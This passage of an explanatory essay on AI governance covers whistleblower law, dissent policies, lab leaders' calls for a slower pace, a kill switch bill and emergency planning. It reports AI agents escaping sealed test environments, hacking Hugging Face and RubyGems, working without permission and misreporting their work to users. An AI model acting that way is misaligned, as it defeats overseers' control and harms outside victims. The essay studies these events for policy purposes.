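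Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would do the same work. By this reasoning, Coxon's departure from Anthropic did little harm to safety work, since the company has plenty of safety researchers and he wasn't one of them. The argument for staying is much stronger for a safety engineer at a company that employs very few.

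The argument for staying to make the company safer is also convenient for anyone with shares about to vest. Almost everyone can believe that their presence makes the company a bit safer, and Anthropic's leaders say much the same about their company's place in the industry. People who stay for this reason should write down in advance what would make them leave, and show it to someone who will remind them.

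### What the law protects

The table compares the main rules. The American bill is not law.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, even if legal, and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
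| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and substantial and specific dangers that the company has not dealt with properly | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers |
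| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, with protection for people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

SB 53 gives covered employees an advantage in court. They only need to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw.

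The difficult part for staff is qualifying for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read the definition of a covered employee to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors are generally not covered, although companies often hire them to test models.

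SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk also applies to these reports. An employee who fears that a model will contribute to 49 deaths would not normally qualify. An employee who warns that a criminal will use a model already on the market for a cyberattack would not normally qualify either, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. AI executives reportedly fear such attacks as much as anything.

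Suppose someone at OpenAI had warned the attorney general in June 2026 that the hacking tests might get out of control. Even if their job qualified, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe the result could be catastrophic in the legal sense. The attack that followed was alarming, but it did not kill anyone or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. A cautious lawyer might well have advised them to say nothing.

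SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's thread either. He worked on pre-training, so he may not have been a covered employee, and he addressed the public instead of an authority on the law's list. Hubinger and Marks, who still work for Anthropic, face the same problem. If the company ever punished them for their posts, the law's special protections for reports of catastrophic risk would probably not help.

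Fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, though damages from a lawsuit could be much larger. And a report may not lead to any action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene against a danger that breaks no law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced on 15 May 2025 by three senators from each party, would close some of these gaps. It would cover contractors, and protection would not depend on a minimum number of deaths. Employees who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take away these rights.

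Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. The bill protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase it doesn't define, so a company could point to almost any action, however feeble. The bill also leaves out public disclosure, refusal to follow unlawful orders, breaches of state law, and employees of outside organisations who test a company's models. It doesn't make clear whether someone who loses their job would also get compensation for unvested shares, which may be worth far more than their salary.

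In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but they were still only a proposal on 20 August. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, offers less protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it covers employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, so someone who reported a legal but deadly risk would not be protected.

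European rules are more generous about who can speak and where. Under the EU directive, people can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which matters in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies. However, it only protects reports about breaches of EU law, which would not cover every frightening model, and an employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract would probably find it hard to use.

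### Deleting, damaging or leaking weights

None of these laws gives employees the right to delete a model, damage it or give its weights to outsiders. In the United States, intentionally damaging a computer system without permission and stealing trade secrets can both be federal crimes, each with a prison sentence of up to ten years. Federal law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected crime, but this protection would not cover someone who posted the weights online. Under SB 53, tampering with weights or stealing them is a critical safety incident if it causes injury or loss of property.

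American courts rarely accept the defence that breaking the law was necessary to prevent something worse. They generally require that the harm was imminent and that the defendant had no reasonable lawful alternative. An employee who could have called the attorney general or a reporter would struggle to meet the second requirement.

Most people would forgive an employee who deleted a model that was certain to kill thousands of people tomorrow, if deleting it was certain to save them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction above 10% may feel that they are in nearly the same position. But Hubinger's figure is an estimate for all of AI over ten years, so deleting one model on one computer might barely reduce the risk. It would also have the same drawbacks as a deletion that the company ordered.

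The employee could also be mistaken. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026 that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society. A worried minority might be right, but if any employee may destroy a model on their own judgement, the most frightened person with access decides for everyone. Companies would respond by restricting access, first for employees known to worry about safety, which would make it much harder for Shlegeris's ten people to do anything useful.

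Leaking weights is even harder to defend. If a model is too dangerous for its maker to have, it makes no sense to give it to everyone else. Some people may instead want to leak it because, for example, they fear that one company will become too powerful, but a leak would also give criminals and hostile governments permanent access to the model.

Stopping a running model is different because the company can usually restart it. An engineer who thinks an agent is attacking a hospital shouldn't have to choose between asking permission and breaking the law. Companies can prevent this by authorizing every employee who supervises a model to pause it in an emergency, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes.

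### What a dissent policy should contain

As a legal minimum, SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic danger, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

A quarterly report to the board is much too slow for a disagreement about a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might have critical hacking abilities. Even if an employee had objected on the day of the announcement, the report might have reached the board after customers had the model.

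A better policy would give the objector a written answer within five working days, or within 24 hours if the company was about to release a model or start a dangerous run. A named executive would have to explain the decision. If nobody answered in time, the company would delay the release or run until someone did. OpenAI already does something similar by automatically pausing training runs when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert.

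Anyone dissatisfied with the answer should be able to take their objection to a non-executive director without asking a manager first. At Anthropic they should also be able to go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can't investigate every complaint about the company's general direction, so the policy could require staff to identify the decision they object to and the evidence against it. This would exclude Coxon's complaint about the race but allow a complaint that a model had failed an honesty test.

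The protection should cover contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees, and it should extend to anyone who refuses to take part in the disputed work. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. A company could adopt that rule without waiting for a law. It could also let a dismissed objector's shares keep vesting until an independent investigator has decided the case, and promise never to ask departing staff to stay silent about safety.

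Finally, the company should record each objection, the answer and the name of the person who decided, in a form that managers can't quietly edit. Safety staff should be able to search the record, with the objector's name removed where necessary. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' activity in May and the on-call staff dealt with an alert in June. A searchable record could have helped the on-call staff see that their alert was part of something larger.

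## The view that governments must set and enforce the limits

Supporters of government control think someone the public can vote out should have the final say. The people who would lose power or water in a large cyberattack have no vote on an AI company's board, and most have never read its safety framework. The company can answer every staff objection within a day, record each one and still launch the model. An aircraft maker's engineers know a new plane better than any inspector does, but few people would let the maker decide alone whether it may carry passengers.

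A law can also bind all competing developers at once. Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, because a company that stopped alone could lose its business to the careless one. If all of them had to stop at the same threshold, none would lose ground by being cautious. The threshold would also be harder to weaken, because a legislature would have to vote to change it, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new document.

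In September 2026, several of the people who run these companies asked for limits of this kind.

### The September calls for a slower pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke first, publishing an essay on 6 September that argued no lab should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

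According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for it. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but cannot solve the problem alone. He therefore wants outside intervention, including coordination between countries, to enforce commitments to formal safety standards. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become normal in the industry until shared standards exist. According to the same article, OpenAI still aims to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years.

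Those two aims are hard to reconcile. OpenAI would decide for itself when it needed to slow down, and it has already said publicly how fast it hopes to go. Pachocki's request for outside enforcement is the more useful part of his proposal.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

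Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in the same way.
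2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers. It cannot take the second step without help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from doing this for profit. Amodei therefore says some kinds of coordination will need government support. The third step is the responsibility of governments.

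Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that requires testing of frontier models and lets the government block unsafe ones, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also endorsed a slower pace. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to delay its public share offering. The delay might spare OpenAI some investor pressure, but it doesn't slow any training.

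None of these leaders promised to stop on a particular date or at a particular capability. The steps they offered to take alone would mostly let outsiders observe their work. That is valuable, but an evaluator who sees a dangerous training run may not be able to stop it.

Some people who favour regulation distrust the company leaders asking for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself. These arguments are compatible, because agreeing with a chief executive that the industry needs a limit on its pace doesn't mean letting him set it.

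### From voluntary promises to a licence

In November, Amodei outlined the law he wanted in more detail. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. He still considers a complete stop to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

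Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies disclose more about their safety work. But Amodei now argues that it is time for binding rules, because frontier models, like planes, are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed.

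The comparison with aviation helps explain why a company shouldn't approve its own product, but it is less helpful as a guide to designing regulation. Aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from, and they know fairly well which tests predict that a wing will hold. AI developers don't yet have tests like that. An AI system can also do damage before release, unlike a plane in a hangar. OpenAI's research prototype did so without ever coming close to release, so a licence that applied only at launch would not have covered it.

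The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to rely on the staff of the companies it oversees. To avoid this, it would need to pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and have its own computers to test them on.

The speed limit may be the hardest element to write into law. A regulator would have the same trouble measuring AI's contribution to research as Anthropic had with its own threshold. It could instead limit something it can measure, such as the computing power that AI agents may use for research without human review. Companies would find ways around any such limit, so officials would have to revise it often.

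The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding limits. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary agreement with the industry, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

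The leaders of six large technology companies signed the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

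Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), but Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could prevent an American official from mistaking a runaway Chinese model for a deliberate attack, though it wouldn't make either country develop AI more slowly.

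### What developers must already publish, report and audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes a similar duty, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of that year. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply.

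The Code requires developers to look further ahead than the American laws do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that a framework under the Code must include at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach it. Officials could use that estimate to prepare before such a model exists.

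Deadlines for reporting an incident vary widely. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, its developer would have two days to report it under the European Code. New York would allow 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which a long blackout could easily cause. The European deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

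A short reporting deadline only helps once the company understands what has happened. OpenAI's staff noticed odd behaviour by its agents in May 2026 but didn't recognise its importance until July. A duty to report near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, would get warnings to the government earlier. It would also produce many trivial reports that officials would have to read.

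Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Code calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, though it allows exceptions. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure.

An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own framework, but it is badly suited to decisions about a single model. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for less than four weeks, and an annual auditor could have arrived 11 months later. At the pace Amodei describes, two years is also a long time to wait for the first audit.

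US state penalties are modest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, which a large developer could easily pay. The European Commission has a stronger power. Under the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it refuses.

Congress may still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that version, a weak federal law could have blocked stronger state requirements. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill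 Switch Bill* (2026). Nobody had published matching bill text by the end of the month.

### The kill switch bill and the proposals to ban or pause

None of the three state laws is designed for an emergency in which officials want a model turned off within hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is meant to fill that gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

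The bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

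The bill defines a loss of control quite broadly. According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the term means a model carrying out a risky action that the developer did not intend. GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept working without permission and sometimes used outside tools unsafely, might have met that definition in a fairly minor way.

The rules on which systems count are much narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that the computing used to train a system must have cost more than $100 million, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read strictly, the second condition would exclude a new model for months after its launch, because it would have no earnings from the year before. Regulators might solve this by treating successive versions as one system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure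 Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on coverage, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A more serious gap is that the bill would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack began in a structured test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

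The exclusion is understandable because testers deliberately provoke models into behaving badly, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. But once an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the event is no longer just a test. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion whenever a model's actions affect anything outside the test environment, and by covering internal deployment.

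The fines would also deter some companies more than others. A system that earned $500 million a year would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. One that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day. Its owner could defy a shutdown order and still make money, at least until a court intervened.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In January he becomes chair of the Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking position in the House. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

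Some members of Congress, including Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, want more than a kill switch. By October, some Democrats had proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development, but Congress has enacted neither. Unlike an emergency shutdown, both measures would apply before anyone had built the dangerous system, but they are harder to draft. A ban needs a test for something that doesn't exist yet, and developers could fail that test by accident or evade it on purpose. If a pause has no condition for ending it, companies will lobby for an end date throughout.

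### What a public emergency plan needs

The power to shut down a model is only one part of an emergency plan. Officials must find out that something is wrong, recognise that it is serious, know who can give the order, contain the system and then repair the damage.

Somani and colleagues found that most warning of a loss of control comes from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Detection is harder for models with published weights, because anyone can change them and run them unobserved. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, require companies to report risks and incidents, and track large computing resources.

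*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regularly interview AI company employees and place resident inspectors at the companies, like those at American nuclear plants. To illustrate the need, the paper describes a hypothetical developer whose newest model makes research ten times faster. Evaluators can't tell whether the model is lying, and a few employees are alarmed but don't know which official to call. The company continues because it fears a less careful rival. A resident inspector would at least learn about the disagreement inside the company.

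Officials need an agreed threshold for acting on a warning. A plan could start with three levels. If an agent reached the internet from a sealed environment, the company would tell a duty officer within an hour. If the agent broke into an outside system, government specialists would join the response. If the company couldn't stop the agent within an hour, or found that it had copied its weights elsewhere, the duty officer would ask for a shutdown order. Setting the thresholds beforehand matters more than the exact numbers, because people in a crisis tend to wait for more evidence.

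Someone must then have authority to give the order, with a deputy who can do so at any hour. In the United States, it is unclear who has that authority. The kill switch bill would give it to Homeland Security, while the Commerce Department controls exports and the Pentagon is a major customer. Wasil and colleagues recommend assigning these responsibilities in advance and creating a specialised emergency unit. They also want regular drills, because an agency may discover only during a drill that two offices each expected the other to act.

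Containment may have to reach well beyond the developer. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that other measures may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. If an agent is running on stolen cloud accounts, for instance, the cloud provider has to shut it down, so the plan should include cloud companies and network operators. The government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so in that case it can only help the likely victims defend themselves.

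Recovery gets the least attention. Hospitals and banks may have to restore their systems, investigators need the weights and logs, and customers need a substitute in the meantime. Somebody also has to decide when the model may return to service and what evidence is enough to allow it.

China has an official structure for most of this. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs and issuing warnings, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Authorities have used this system for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 the government listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. A standards committee then published guidelines for AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

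The structure is more developed than the rules it contains so far. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Developers of public chatbots must pass an official assessment before release, but the assessment covers topics such as socialist values and discrimination more than catastrophic risk. They recommend that China require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and adopt safety frameworks like those of Western companies. This would supply the missing thresholds for the first two phases.

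The study focuses more on prevention than on emergency response, so it has less to offer on how officials would stop a model that had already escaped control. Still, it suggests what China and the United States could borrow from each other. Chinese officials have a chain of command that they have used in real disasters. American companies have detailed thresholds, but no public system takes over when a company fails.

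### Governments have interests of their own

The arguments so far rely on officials using these powers to protect the public. Two American disputes in 2026 give good reasons to doubt that they would.

The first was about military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, describes how Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access and would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, after negotiations collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label officials had previously applied only to foreign adversaries. The same day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

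Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and sued. In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and both orders, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech. A parallel designation was still in force in June. The judge distinguished labeling the company a security threat from choosing another supplier, which a government is free to do if it dislikes a company's terms.

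The second dispute involved an actual shutdown. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

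Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public technical account, thought it showed "the model working as intended". Outsiders can't tell who was right. The officials may have had better evidence than Moussouris, or may have been continuing the quarrel from February.

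The episode shows that the federal government can already get a leading model withdrawn worldwide within hours. But the order affected customers and left Anthropic free to train its next model, and the department relied on an export law. The essay argues that such a stop is no substitute for a pause under rules the company knew beforehand, because nobody can predict, contest or rely on the stop.

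Officials can also be biased towards doing too little. A few weeks earlier, the same administration had barred mandatory licensing of AI models in an executive order, fearing that tougher rules would slow the country in its race with China. A government may want a powerful model for its armed forces or economic growth from data centres. These aims are respectable but conflict with regulating safety neutrally.

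A kill switch law probably would not give a vindictive president a new weapon, although opponents of government control can reasonably conclude that it would. Officials punished Anthropic in February and forced the suspension in June without any such law, so refusing to write one leaves that power without limits. A good statute would make the government give written reasons, let a judge see the classified evidence, and end any shutdown order after perhaps 14 days unless the judge extended it. It would also forbid using a shutdown to punish a company for refusing a contract. These protections would not stop every abuse. Judge Lin took about a month to block the February measures, and a company can lose a lot of customers in that time.

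### What governments should ask of company plans

Officials could start preparing with the companies before a licensing system exists by requiring each large developer to file its contingency plans confidentially with one agency. A plan should list the people who can stop a model, their deputies, the locations of all copies of the weights, and the customers, such as hospitals, that would need a replacement. It should also record how long the last practice shutdown took. Much of this information would help an attacker, so the plan should not be published, but an independent auditor could read it and tell the public whether it was complete.

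The agency should then test the plans in joint exercises, some without notice. OpenAI's September escape would make a good first scenario, because a written plan might never have revealed how long it took to end the run. Cloud providers and a few likely victims should take part too. Companies already rehearse by themselves, and executives have been briefing Congress on what might follow a disaster, but neither shows whether a company and a government can work together during one.

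The company and the government each need someone on call at all hours. The company's duty officer must have authority to stop a model without consulting the chief executive, and the government's must be able to understand what the caller is describing. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to understand such reports. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly three days before OpenAI began shutting down its tests. A national desk that received reports from victims as well as developers might have connected the attack to the tests sooner.

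Companies will report problems early only if doing so doesn't ruin them. The state attorneys general who questioned OpenAI after the July attack gave every company lawyer a reason to recommend silence until the facts are clear. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Code already says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American pilots have stronger protection. They can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and they usually escape a penalty if the violation was accidental and they reported it promptly.

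AI developers could have similar terms. A company that reported a suspected loss of control within 24 hours would not face a fine for the report or for an honest mistake in it. The protection would not cover concealment or recklessness, and victims could still sue for the damage. Employees who report need separate whistleblower protection, because a promise not to fine the company does not stop it from firing them.

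## The view that the alarm is exaggerated or self-serving

Licences, kill switches and embedded evaluators are justified only if the people asking for them are roughly right about the danger. Many critics think those people are wrong or acting out of self-interest. The critics come from both the left and the right. Within a day of each other, the conservative commentator Ann Coulter, in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026), and the socialist magazine Jacobin, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accused AI companies of profiting from fear.

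Critics often combine four complaints. They say that talk of catastrophe advertises the product, that it encourages rules that favor the largest companies, that insiders frighten one another, and that the same insiders are preparing to save themselves. Answering one complaint may not answer the others. The first and last are also hard to reconcile, because someone who spends their own money on a secret shelter is probably not faking fear to sell software.

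### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies the term to Anthropic's warnings in Jacobin. An investor who hears that a machine might end the human race also hears that it may be the most powerful machine ever built. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He recalls that Elon Musk and others called for an immediate moratorium in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start, because John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to tie together unrelated projects in a grant proposal.

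Anthropic's history offers some support for this view. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) notes that Claude reached number one in the app rankings after the company's row with the Pentagon. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it might find and exploit unpatched flaws in browsers and operating systems, and that explanation was also strong advertising for a security product.

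But advertising is a poor explanation for much of what happened later that year. Coxon left unvested shares behind. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the uproar could complicate Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before launch, giving up whatever the model would have earned, and its stated reason, that the model was not always honest with users about its work, was unlikely to help it sell other products.

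Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not", and that the risks may still be real. This modest form of the criticism holds up, and it gives journalists a good reason to ask for evidence before repeating a frightening number. It is harder to show that fear has made the companies rich. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that investors put in billions more whenever someone predicts doom, but investors could also see the models getting much better at writing code.

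The strongest version of this view fails. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and lists loss of control among the fears that have not come to pass. But by October 2026, when he wrote this, OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. They had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). Jones's complaint that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone is better founded.

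The writer Cory Doctorow suspects that the industry and the press have exaggerated the hacks. *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him comparing the agents' dialogue to a rejected script. He may well be right about the dialogue, since models learn to write partly from science fiction, but the intrusion was still real. Butterick (2026), a lawyer opposing AI companies in eight copyright cases, dismisses science-fiction scenarios in *Big AI to humanity* as "primarily a vessel for fear", yet he agrees that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containers.

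### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the old example of US airlines capturing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline.

Several critics think a slowdown would serve AI companies' commercial interests. Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from Chinese competitors. The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, whom Tangermann also quotes, adds that a slowdown could stop smaller American rivals from catching up and save OpenAI money on research. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the companies' finances explain the calls to slow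 down more than safety does. They point to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already setting up their own standards body. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the companies building AI decide how the public governs them is a more immediate danger than AI itself.

Amodei's request for help with antitrust law is the easiest of his proposals to criticize. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product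 liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of official approval. The EU is extending strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to standalone software from 9 December.

Liability works well for a hack like the one on Hugging Face, because the victim can sue. It works poorly when the damages exceed the company's assets, and it can't address extinction.

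The companies also have a reasonable defence, because California's heavier duties and the kill switch bill both spare smaller developers. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would hold back the leaders while smaller rivals caught up, but a rule that froze every company where it stood would preserve the leaders' advantage. Whether a rule favours the leaders therefore depends largely on its wording, which they have the money to influence.

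This objection is stronger than the other three because it can hold even if the danger is real. A company can be right that AI needs regulating and still propose rules that favour itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People without a stake in the companies should write the rules, and any antitrust exemption should be narrow. It could let developers share incident reports and agree on safety tests with officials present, while forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers.

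### A shared subculture

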